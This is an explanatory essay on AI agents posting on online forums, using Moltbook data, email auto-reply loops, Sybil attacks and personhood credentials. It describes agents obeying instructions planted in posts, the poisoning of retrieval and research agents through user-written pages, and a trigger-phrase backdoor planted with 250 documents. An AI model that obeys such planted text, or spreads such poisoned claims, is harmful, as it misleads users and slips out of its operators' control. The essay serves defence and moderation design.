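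Limiting forwarding can slow a message without much reducing the number of people it eventually reaches. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the spread of a message through networks they had reconstructed from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Each member of a group that received the message had some chance of forwarding it to other groups, up to the limit. Reducing the limit from 256 to five delayed the spread by a factor of up to 100. But a message that people were very keen to share still reached nearly everyone, because the groups had so many members in common.

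The delay matters most if people lose interest. In the simulations, a message that stayed interesting for 100 rounds reached more than half the people, and one that stayed interesting for 150 reached almost everyone. Around round 50 would have been a good time to stop the message, because many people had seen it but not yet passed it on. In practice, 80% of the images in the data circulated for no more than two days.

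People can also get around the limits, and *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) concluded that this was easy. The study examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups on WhatsApp. WhatsApp had marked some images and videos as "forwarded many times", but 59% of their duplicates lacked the mark. A picture may lose its forwarding history, for example, when someone saves it and sends it as a new one.

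Much of this doesn't carry over to agents. Under WhatsApp's rule, people could still reach 50 chats by forwarding a message ten times, but most presumably didn't bother. Software can easily repeat an action ten times. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) also suggests that friction can help people distinguish true from false information by reducing time pressure, but making an agent wait doesn't improve its thinking.

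The delay itself still helps with agents, since it gives moderators and other members time to react before an agent has posted in fifty threads. A firm cap on total posts also helps, as long as the operator can't get another allowance by opening another account.

### One operator with 400 accounts

On the invented forum, one operator with 400 accounts, each posting five times a day, can write 2,000 posts a day, as many as all 40 agents wrote before the cap. If the original agents also keep posting 200 times a day in total, agents will again write more than half of all posts.

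This is the many-accounts problem, known in computer science as a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can pass as several except under unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having nearly equal resources. For example, if a site requires each account to solve a puzzle that takes some computing power, an operator with 400 times the power of an ordinary member can solve enough puzzles for 400 accounts.

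In February 2026, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a disguised maths problem before a post became publicly visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that in the following week, daily posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook had also relaxed its rules about following other agents, which may explain some of the increase. But the puzzle was designed for agents to solve, so it was unlikely to limit how many agents one person could run.

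Moltbook also shows that a count of accounts can be misleading. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed database, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nothing limited how quickly anyone could register new ones. Neowin reports that one demonstration of this weakness created more than 400,000 agents. If the 1.5 million includes those, they made up over a quarter of the total, and the rest average about 65 per owner.

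*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only about 185,000 of the registered agents had posted or commented by October 6, 2026. Registering an agent took a single request, and an owner confirmed it afterwards by email and a post on X, so some of the 1.5 million may never have had a confirmed owner. The figure of 88 therefore describes registrations, not how many active agents a typical owner ran. It is still a good reason not to treat each agent's opinion as independent.

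A strict cap for labelled agents also gives operators a reason to leave off the label. If labelled agents may post five times a day and everyone else 50 times, an unlabelled agent can post ten times as much as a labelled one. The forum should therefore limit every account and keep the gap between the two caps no larger than necessary.

### The price newcomers pay

A forum can try to discourage extra accounts by restricting new ones. If each account may post only once a day during its first month, an operator with 400 new accounts is limited to 400 posts a day, but only for that month. Under the same limit, someone who joins to ask why their boiler keeps switching off can't answer a follow-up question until the next day.

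*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, uses game theory to show that a community can't easily avoid treating newcomers worse when people can change names freely. In their model, people gain by cooperating but can cheat, leave and return under a new name. If members treat newcomers as well as established members, a cheat loses nothing by starting again. Newcomers therefore have to accept worse treatment until they have built up a reputation, and no other arrangement in the model achieves much more cooperation.

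In the model, newcomers accept poor treatment at first because established members will treat them well later. A real person with one question may never return to benefit from that. An agent operator can avoid the poor treatment by opening accounts long before using them, or by buying old ones.

Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees as an alternative, but a fee high enough to discourage cheats may keep out people who can't afford it. They also proposed having a trusted intermediary give each person one permanent pseudonym for a community, using cryptography so that nobody could trace it to a name. People could then remain anonymous but couldn't rejoin under a new pseudonym after a ban.

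### Tying the limit to a person or operator

These ideas, and several newer ones, all try to make the 400th account harder to obtain than the first:

| What the limit depends on | What 400 accounts would take | What it costs real people |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Patience, or money for old accounts | Newcomers can't take part fully |
| A $10 deposit | $4,000, which the operator loses if banned | Some can't pay, or have no bank card |
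| Operator registration | False registrations, because honest ones share an allowance | Operators have to identify themselves to the forum |
| A passkey | A few hours of unlocking a device | People need a suitable device |
| A biometric scan | 400 different faces or irises | A leak exposes something they can't change |
| A personhood credential | 400 people who lend or sell theirs | They need an issuer that will accept them |

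Registration places no burden on ordinary members, so it is the natural place to start. The music service Spotify made this kind of change in July 2026, when it began applying some of its limits to each developer instead of each app, according to its *Web API Changelog* (2026). It also raised the number of apps a developer may have from one to 25, but they all share the same allowance. If the invented forum did this and its 40 agents had 12 operators, a daily cap of five posts per operator instead of per agent would allow 60 posts a day instead of 200.

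Reddit will start cutting off unregistered apps on January 12, 2027, and will close its remaining public interface in March, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). About 14,000 apps had registered by early October 2026. Reddit staff quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) say public apps and bots should move to the company's own developer platform. The move will make it easier to see who runs each app or bot, but moderators who wrote their own tools may have to rebuild them. An operator who wants to stay hidden can instead have software use the ordinary website through a browser.

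### Reddit's human checks

In March 2026, Reddit introduced human verification for some accounts that present themselves as people. It checks whether a person is behind the account, and need not reveal who that person is. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman expected checks to be rare and to affect only accounts that seem "fishy". The signals Reddit uses include how quickly an account writes or posts, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Reddit may restrict an account that fails the check.

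At first, people could pass with Apple's Face ID or with a passkey, a sign-in key that they usually unlock with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit was also considering World ID, Sam Altman's scheme that uses a biometric scan to prove someone is human. Age verification laws in some countries and US states may require government ID, though Reddit doesn't prefer this method. Help Net Security quotes Huffman's promise that no system Reddit uses will reveal people's real identities to Reddit, or their usernames and activity to anyone else.

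Checking only suspicious accounts spares most people the trouble. Suppose 2% of the invented forum's 2,000 people have no suitable device or refuse to use it. If the forum checked everyone, it would lose 40 people, as many as it has agents. The classifier described earlier flagged 136 accounts, 100 of which belong to people. If the forum checked only those accounts, it would lose about two people.

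A selective check catches an operator only if something triggers it. Rate limits can make a trigger less likely, because 400 accounts that each post five times a day don't look unusually fast. Moderators would first have to find the connections between the accounts, using the similarity networks described earlier, and could then ask the whole group to verify.

A passkey check is weak evidence of how many people are behind a group of accounts, because one person can use the same phone to pass for several of them. At 30 seconds each, 400 checks would take three hours and 20 minutes, which is tedious but feasible for anyone running a serious campaign. Some passkeys are also stored in software, so a passkey doesn't always prove that a person was present. To stop someone with 400 accounts from getting 400 posting allowances, the forum has to be able to tell when two accounts belong to the same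 person.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, proposes a way to do this without collecting names. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a foundation, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
2. The issuer gives that person a digital credential to keep on a device.
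3. When the person joins a forum, the device proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing whose it is.
4. The device also gives the forum a pseudonym, which stays the same on that forum but is different on every other site.

The forum can then apply one daily limit to all the accounts under a pseudonym and keep someone out after a ban. If the system works as designed, neither the issuer nor another website can use the pseudonym to find out what that person posts.

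People have to trust that the credential protects their privacy, and it protects them less if the issuer keeps the documents or scans used to check them. Issuers also gain the power to decide who may take part in public discussion. People without identity documents could be shut out, and so could dissidents who are afraid to approach a government office. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers to give people a choice. A person might then get a credential from each, but five issuers would still limit them to five posting allowances rather than, say, 400.

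The forum could also let people post without a credential, but less often. Each daily post it allows per unverified account gives a newcomer one post and the operator 400, because the operator has 400 accounts. Even at one post a day per account, the operator could write twice as many posts as the 40 labelled agents, which can write 200 in total under the five-post cap.

Resale is harder to prevent. Suppose people will rent out their credentials for $5 a month. An operator could rent 400 for $2,000 and publish 60,000 posts a month, at a little over three cents each. The expense would put off someone who wants to win an argument about a street, but probably not a government or a company with a product to sell. Issuers can make credentials harder to pass on by tying them to a device or a face, though this further reduces privacy. Limiting each credential to fewer posts also raises the operator's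 price per post, but it restricts honest members too.

Finally, someone who passes a face scan can still let an agent write under their account, so a "verified human" badge beside every comment would mislead readers about who wrote it. The forum can use the credential to count posts without displaying a badge, so that the person's own posts and their agent's posts share one daily allowance.

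## Preventing agents from endlessly answering one another

Even with a cap of five posts a day, the 40 agents in the invented forum could spend all 200 of their daily posts answering one another. Each reply gives the other agents something new to answer, and agents don't stop because they are bored or tired, as people do. A rate limit restricts how fast the exchange can go, but whether it ends on its own depends on how many further replies each post attracts.

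### The reply number

The reply number, *R*, is the average number of further agent posts that one agent post sets off. If one post sets off *R* replies on average, and each of those sets off *R* more, there will be *R*² replies to replies, then *R*³, and so on. The expected size of the whole chain, including the first post, is

$$S = 1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} \qquad \text{for } R < 1$$

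The formula follows because multiplying the series by *R* removes only its first term, so *RS* = *S* − 1. If *R* is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink, so the sum grows without limit.

Suppose each of the 40 agents answers a new agent post with a probability of 2%. Then *R* is 40 × 0.02, or 0.8, and a post leads to a chain of five posts on average, including the original. (The exact value of *R* is 0.78, because agents don't answer themselves.) Chain lengths vary a lot, and about 45% of posts get no agent reply.

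At 3%, *R* is 1.2. About two thirds of chains still die out by chance, but the rest keep growing until something outside them stops them. The twentieth round of replies contains 38 posts on average and comes after ten hours if agents check the forum every half hour. The daily cap would stop the chain, but only after the agents had used up posts that could have answered people's questions.

Small changes in *R*, the average number of agent replies to each agent post, matter most when it is close to 1. The average chain has five posts when *R* is 0.8, ten when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. *R* also rises with the number of agents. If each agent answers 2% of agent posts, going from 40 agents to 50 raises *R* from 0.8 to 1. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this increase, because no agent behaves differently.

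Moderators can estimate *R* from the forum's records as the share of agent posts that reply to other agent posts. If agents write 200 posts in a day and 160 of them answer agents, *R* is 0.8. The other 40 posts start the chains by answering people or opening new threads.

### Loops before language models

Email had this problem long before forums did. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday and both switch on automatic replies. Once one of them sends the other an automatic reply, each reply triggers exactly one more, so *R* is 1 and the exchange continues indefinitely without growing. On a mailing list that forwards every message to all members, three such responders can produce an *R* of 2, because each reply triggers the other two.

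RFC 3834, an internet standard that Keith Moore wrote in 2004 under the title *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, gives rules to prevent this:

- An automatic reply carries a hidden field that marks it as automatic, and other responders don't answer messages with that mark.
- A responder doesn't send the same sender the same reply more than once in several days.
- The reply has an empty return address, so a failed delivery doesn't produce yet another message.
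- A personal responder answers only messages that list its owner as a recipient, which keeps it from answering most mailing lists.

The mark brings *R* to zero if everyone uses it, while the limit on repeated replies works even if only one of the two responders follows it. A forum needs both kinds of rule, since some operators won't label their agents. The forum also has to count replies between two accounts instead of looking for identical text, because an agent words each reply differently.

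Wikipedia's scripted bots seemed to have a similar problem. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined ten years of edits in 13 language editions. On English Wikipedia, bots undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times each, while people undid other people's edits an average of three times each. The paper described some of these exchanges as fights that lasted for years.

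In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined the bots' edits and found that most were routine maintenance. For example, one bot would update the links to a page after editors moved it, and a different bot would change them again after another move. The second edit undid the first, but the bots were not in conflict. Real conflicts occurred, but were much rarer than the counts of undone edits suggested. A moderator who finds two agents constantly answering each other should therefore read some of the exchange before stopping it, because the agents may be doing something useful, such as keeping a thread about bus times up to date.

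### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest test so far of what agents do when people rarely interrupt them. It opened on January 27, 2026, and works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. The agents run on OpenClaw, a program their owners install, and follow a checklist they download from Moltbook.

By October 6, De Marzo and colleagues had collected 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 agents in 33,324 communities. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week soon after the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, agents were writing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, and only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

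Larger discussions had more separate replies, but their reply chains were hardly any longer. In discussions with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain typically had three levels and rarely more than seven. Interest also faded quickly, and a ten-hour-old post received comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. This decline probably ended many exchanges that no rule would have stopped.

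Among agents, a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations, none of which accounted for the gap: that big discussions attract more downvotes, that votes follow the author's standing, that votes stop arriving before comments do, and that big discussions contain more argument. The gap matters to anyone who uses agents' votes to rank posts, because a long discussion among agents is weaker evidence of approval than a long discussion among people.

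Agents also rarely replied to those who had replied to them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 30% to 60% in many human communities. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports 2.69% over two months, but cites an estimate of 19.7% for the first three and a half days.

The agents' instructions probably explain some of this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the checklist didn't tell agents to check for replies to their own posts until about March 1, and that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. Moltbook then made answering those replies the top priority. In the four days of data after the change, the share of threads in which the author took part barely moved, from 13.1% to 12.7%. Four days may have been too short, or the agents may have had other reasons not to return.

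Most forums notify members when someone answers them, which gives an agent that receives the notifications a reason to return. Moltbook's agents didn't get these notifications for the first month, so other forums can't assume that their threads will stay as shallow as Moltbook's.

A few pairs did keep answering each other. In the 30 days that Mukherjee and colleagues recorded, the agents ahmiao and moltalphahk exchanged 260 direct replies, 137 in one direction and 123 in the other, across more than 100 posts, usually with one reply each way. Another agent answered the same partner 66 times under a single post. A limit on replies per thread would have stopped the 66 replies but not the 260. Stopping those would require a limit on how often two agents may answer each other across the whole site.

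### Why one reply number fits Moltbook poorly

If agents wrote every post and comment on Moltbook, *R* would be the number of comments divided by the total number of posts and comments. That is 19.6 million out of 23.8 million, or about 0.82, which implies an average chain of 5.7. This average matches the totals because it was calculated from them, so the match is not evidence for the model. A useful test would be to check whether the model also predicts where the replies go.

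In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) measured this for threads from Moltbook's first week that had at least one comment. The share of comments that answer other comments is from *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*.

| | Predicted with *R* = 0.82 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replies to the opening post | 0.82 | 5.57 |
| Replies to each first-level comment | 0.82 | 0.153 |
| Share of comments that answer another comment | 82% | 6.6% |

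Leaving out threads without comments, as Eziz did, would raise the first prediction only to about 1.5. The model fails because agents mostly replied to opening posts rather than to each other's comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly found that 6.5% of comments in early threads received a reply. People reply to each other more often. In five pairs of communities on similar subjects, *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that 66.3% of comments on Reddit answered another comment, compared with 6.4% on Moltbook.

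A better model uses two reply numbers, *R*₀ for opening posts and *R*₁ for comments. The expected number of comments in a thread is then

$$\frac{R_0}{1-R_1}$$

Eziz estimated *R*₁ at 0.154 from how quickly deep threads become rare. With that value and an *R*₀ of 5.57, the formula gives 6.6 comments per thread, close to the actual average of 6.43. The estimates of *R*₀ and *R*₁ came from the same threads as that average, so the match shows only that the model is consistent with the data.

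When *R*₁ is high, agents are caught in long exchanges that moderators need to interrupt. A high *R*₀ means that every new thread attracts many agents, so moderators need to limit how many may answer an opening post.

Neither number includes influence that happens without a direct reply. An agent may read a thread and then open a new one on the same subject, or comment under the same post without replying to anyone. Mukherjee and colleagues found that other agents later commented on the same post after 99.75% of one active agent's comments. But that agent may have chosen busy threads, where others would have commented anyway.

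### People and spam in the Moltbook data

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 62.8% of agents' posts on Moltbook were short commands for creating or managing digital tokens, not conversation. On February 9, the day with the most posts, these commands made up 96% of the 371,221 total. Other agents had little reason to answer the commands, and only 8.2% received a comment, compared with 61.3% of other posts.

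A few accounts also flooded some posts with repetitive text. De Marzo and colleagues found that 33,578 posts, under 1% of the total, had about ten million comments, roughly half of all those collected. They excluded these posts from their main analysis because of the spam.

The two kinds of spam distort *R* in opposite directions. Removing the flooded posts lowers *R* from 0.82 to about 0.70 and the average chain from 5.7 to 3.3. Removing the token commands instead leaves 11.54 comments per post in the two-month data, which gives an *R* of about 0.92 and an average chain of 12.5. A forum should therefore remove obvious spam before estimating *R*, and record what it removed so that later estimates are comparable.

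Human involvement also makes the data harder to interpret. Moltbook doesn't check whether an agent acts on its own, so a person can write a post and have an agent submit it. Even when agents write their own posts, their owners choose their goals and personas. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) therefore describes Moltbook as a hybrid system of humans and AI. Mukherjee and colleagues found 2,328 agents linked to the X account of Moltbook's creator, who they say made many of them for maintenance and testing. The ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion were all linked to that account.

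It is therefore hard to tell how much of the activity agents would have produced without such direction. The finding that threads were shallow is better supported than the totals, because several studies reported it in different samples. But the agents in those studies were following Moltbook's checklist, and a different checklist might have produced different threads.

### How content drifts

A chain of replies can change what agents write as well as how much. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put agents in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Both agents in a pair picked a name from a short list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last few rounds and didn't know it belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a single name,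 a convention that nobody had chosen for them.

In a naming game run by Ashery and colleagues, some names became the convention more often than chance would explain, even when agents with no history had shown no preference between them. They call this collective bias. A moderator who tests an agent by itself could therefore miss a bias that appears only when several agents interact. A large enough minority that always used another name could also overturn the convention. But the game rewarded agents for choosing the same name, which a forum normally doesn't do.

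There is also evidence that agents copy without any such reward. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that left notes for each other on a small public wiki in May and June 2026. Most were active for only an hour or two, so anything one group passed to the next had to be on the wiki. The records show what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

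The agents copied what they saw, roughly in proportion to how much of it was visible. When a page took up a fifth of the list of recent edits, agents chose it about a fifth of the time. New arrivals built their usernames from pieces of recent ones, so 1,201 names contained only 256 different pieces. When most examples on a page used one wording and most examples elsewhere on the wiki used another, agents used the page's wording 72% of the time.

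For each choice between two forms of wording, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a task, the study estimated the probability of writing form A as

$$P(A) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

where *ρ* is the share of earlier uses on the page that took form A, and *μ*_A and *μ*_B are the probabilities that an agent writes A or B out of habit, whatever the page shows. For terms invented on the wiki, the two habits added up to 0.09 on average, so agents copied the page about 91% of the time. For capital letters, number formats and similar matters, the habits added up to 0.28, and copying fell to 72%.

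New terms were therefore the easiest to plant. Suppose an early agent on the invented forum calls the street closure "the school-safety scheme". Later agents might repeat the name until it looks like the established one, even though it takes a side. A false claim could spread the same way, though the wiki study measured the spread of words, not beliefs. The study's agents may also have had similar instructions and tasks, which could explain some of the similarity, and the records don't include what they read.

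Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, seem to disagree. They found that Moltbook's agents hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with or to the reactions they received. The average topic of the site's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained varied, and no lasting leaders emerged.

Both findings can be right. Li and colleagues looked for lasting changes in an agent, while the wiki study looked at what an agent wrote while it could see a page. An agent can copy a thread's wording without carrying it into other threads. If that is what happens, the drift is mostly in the thread, and moderators can interrupt it by correcting or closing the thread without changing the agents.

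Agents may also follow instructions they find in posts, because the thread and the operator's instructions are part of the same prompt and the model may not keep them apart. A post that asks its readers to repeat it could therefore spread even among agents that would not otherwise have answered. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 18% of 39,026 Moltbook posts contained language encouraging some action. Many of these requests were presumably harmless, and the figure doesn't measure how often agents complied.

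Operators can tell their agents to treat posts only as material to discuss, but models don't follow this reliably. Restricting an agent's permissions gives stronger protection, because no post can make the agent do something the software doesn't allow.

### Ways to stop a chain

If each agent in the invented forum answers 3% of agent posts, *R* is 1.2 without any remedy. The five remedies below have different effects on this forum.

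| Remedy | Effect on the chain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled agents don't answer each other | Each round is about 0.69 times the size of the last, if 30 of the 40 agents are labelled | Unlabelled agents keep it going |
| No more than three rounds of replies | A chain averages 5.4 posts | Agents continue in a new thread |
| A person must post between two agent posts | Agents can't get more than one post ahead of people in a thread | A hidden agent counts as a person |
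| A random delay averaging six hours | The twentieth round takes five days instead of ten hours | The chain still grows |
| Only people's votes rank the feed | *R* falls if agents answer what they see first and people prefer other posts | Agents can read the newest posts directly |

A rule that stops labelled agents from answering each other works like the mark on automatic emails. If every agent had a label, *R* would be zero. With ten unlabelled agents, a labelled agent's post still attracts an average of 0.3 replies from them. An unlabelled agent's post attracts 0.3 from them and 0.9 from the labelled agents, which mistake its author for a person. At these rates, each round of replies shrinks to about 0.69 times the size of the last. If only four agents had labels, each round would be 1.19 times the size of the last, almost as bad as having no rule. The rule also prevents one labelled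 agent from correcting another's mistake.

A maximum chain length that applies to everyone works whether or not agents are labeled, but it also cuts off people's conversations. It would have done little on Moltbook, where most comments answered the opening post directly. It would hardly have affected the pair that exchanged 260 replies, since they rarely wrote much under any one post.

Requiring a human turn between agent comments deals with crowded threads as well as long ones, because a second agent has to wait for a person no matter which comment it wants to answer. The drawback is greatest in quiet threads, where no other agent can correct the first agent's wrong answer if nobody else visits. A hidden agent can also defeat the rule by trading replies with a labelled agent indefinitely, which is a good reason to investigate any account that mostly replies to agents.

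Delaying replies can reduce their number as well as slow a chain down, if agents check the thread again before posting. When 40 agents see a question at the same moment, several may answer it. If they wait for different lengths of time and then post only if nobody has replied, usually just one will answer. Each post then gets at most one agent reply, so *R* can't rise above 1, but two agents can still take turns forever. It's unclear how much a delay alone would reduce replies. Eziz found that 98% of the Moltbook comments that got a reply got it within five minutes. After a delay, agents that look only at the newest comments might miss older ones, or they might simply answer later.

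Ranking by human votes deals with drift as well as volume, because agents that copy what they see would more often copy posts that people valued. Agents' own votes are a poor substitute. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments on Moltbook received no upvotes, while the ten accounts that wrote the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes. Human votes are imperfect too, because new posts have few of them, hidden agents can vote as people, and people may upvote a quarrel between two agents because it is funny.

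The invented forum can combine several of these remedies by adding four conditions to its rule:

1. The software refuses a labelled agent's reply to another agent unless a person has posted in the thread since that agent's post.
2. Any two labelled agents may answer each other no more than five times a week across the whole forum.
3. Agents receive notifications of replies from people but not from other labelled agents.
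4. Moderators recalculate *R* for opening posts and for comments after admitting an agent, and admit no more while *R* for comments is above 0.5.

The limit of 0.5 leaves room for mistakes, because the number of agents would have to double from that level before *R* reached 1. When *R* is 0.5, an agent's comment starts a chain of two comments on average, including itself. An agent that regularly corrects another's errors could ask the moderators for an exception to the weekly limit, since Wikipedia's experience suggests that some repeated exchanges between bots are useful.

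## Keeping agent posts from returning through search, chatbots and training data

These conditions can stop a chain of replies inside the invented forum, but an agent's post can also leave the forum and come back. Suppose an agent writes that closing a street in another town cut traffic by 40%, and gives no source. The claim could then travel like this:

1. A search engine adds the thread to its index.
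2. A resident asks a chatbot whether closing streets works. The chatbot searches the web, finds the thread and repeats the figure.
3. The resident quotes the answer on a neighbourhood website without mentioning the forum.
4. An agent writing for a third site finds both pages and states that closures "typically" cut traffic by 40%.
5. Someone on the forum doubts the figure. Another member looks it up and finds three pages that agree.

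That member has checked the claim in a sensible way, but all three pages repeat one unsupported sentence, and nobody after the first step had to lie for that to happen. Limits on direct replies between agents don't help, because the claim returns through people and other websites.

### Retrieval and training

A post can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web while it answers and adds text from the pages it finds to its prompt. In training, a developer includes the post in the text a model learns from, and the model may later repeat the post's claims without looking anything up.

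| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Time before a post can affect answers | Hours or days | Months, until the developer trains and releases another model |
| What the user can check | Often a link to the thread | Usually nothing that leads back to the post |
| What deleting the post does | The chatbot stops finding it once the search index catches up | Nothing to models that have already learned from it |

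For a small forum, retrieval is a more immediate problem than training data. One post is a tiny part of a training set, but it may be one of only a few pages that answer a particular question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that AI research tools repeatedly retrieve the same few user-written pages, so a short planted text can end up in the answers to many different questions.

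### Marketers who write for chatbots

Companies already pay people to exploit this by writing web content so that chatbots will mention their products, which marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). Reddit attracts a lot of GEO because OpenAI and Google license its discussions, and chatbots often cite them as ordinary people's opinions. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 mentions of a brand, or roughly $25 to $71 each. In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), the founder of another agency said ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of them, so the agency keeps adding new ones.

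Some marketers start whole communities. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes how the AI search company Otterly.AI created four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and filled them with artificial engagement. According to the company, the communities' 240 posts received 474 citations in AI answers before Reddit removed all four communities for content manipulation. The citations then disappeared too, as would be expected if the chatbots had been retrieving the posts and hadn't learned them in training.

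This also harms ordinary members. The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said sellers had been spamming the community to get their products into chatbots' answers, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026). Anyone with an honest question about those treatments now has to ask it elsewhere.

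On July 6, 2026, Reddit announced that it was using language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour and artificial hype, starting when someone creates an account. It said its automated systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the systems also blocked 23 million views of spam a day and revoked almost two million votes. That is about 80 votes for every post or comment caught, so a moderator who suspects a planted recommendation should check who voted for it as well as who wrote it.

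Reddit's main result is a 20% fall in how much spam users see, but reports disagree about the comparison period. The Star compares the first quarter with the same period a year earlier, while Engadget compares it with the previous three months, which would mean a much faster improvement. The figure covers spam of every kind, but Reddit can't count spam it failed to recognise. Reddit attributed the rise in detected spam to better tools, not a meaningful increase in spam. Community moderators still made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025.

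A chatbot's developer can quickly change how much marketers gain from planting posts. Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52% in mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch, the tracking company that measured the drop, didn't know the cause and couldn't rule out a fault in its own data. Reddit's citations in Google's AI Overviews fell by only 11% over the same period, so marketers still had a reason to plant posts on Reddit.

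### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and The Decoder reports that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Schroeder and colleagues infer from the low traffic, poor design and mass duplication that the sites are meant for programs that collect web pages for language models. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit organisation, calls targeting these programs "LLM grooming". The inference is plausible, but publishing copied articles is so cheap that an operator might do it without a clear audience in mind.

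In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that 33% of their answers repeated the network's claims. The following month, for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked four chatbots the same 13 questions, from both Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Separately, 8% of the answers linked to a Pravda site, but most of those disputed the claim or described it as unverified.

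All 34 answers with Pravda links came from the ten questions about obscure claims, and none of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims contained one. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get around chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it.

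These criticisms could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%, though the studies also tested different sets of chatbots. Both percentages depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose, and neither measures how often people encounter propaganda when they ask their own questions.

The two explanations can also both be true. When propagandists invent a story, it starts out in a data void because no reliable outlet has written about an event that didn't happen. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. Voids also occur naturally, and many of the topics on a small town's forum fall into them. For example, few web pages discuss a proposal to close one street, so a single agent's post could supply most of a chatbot's answer about it. Moderators can fill that gap by publishing the council's traffic counts, with a link, where search engines can find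 them.

NewsGuard's audit is weak evidence about whether the articles entered training data. Some accounts cite it as evidence that they did, but Meduza (2025) quotes it as describing an effort to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked at training more directly by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 pages a year later, which is still a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

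DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from those pages, because it used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in December 2023. When given the opening of a false story by the Russian broadcaster RT, the model could complete it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that story at least 17 times. But the model couldn't do the same for text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Developers remove duplicates and filter for quality before training, so a page can be in the archive without a model learning from it.

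DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew" future answers, a stronger claim than its tests support. It also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's answers about Ukraine may well be harder, because its training data contains much other material on the subject.

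### When models learn from other models' text

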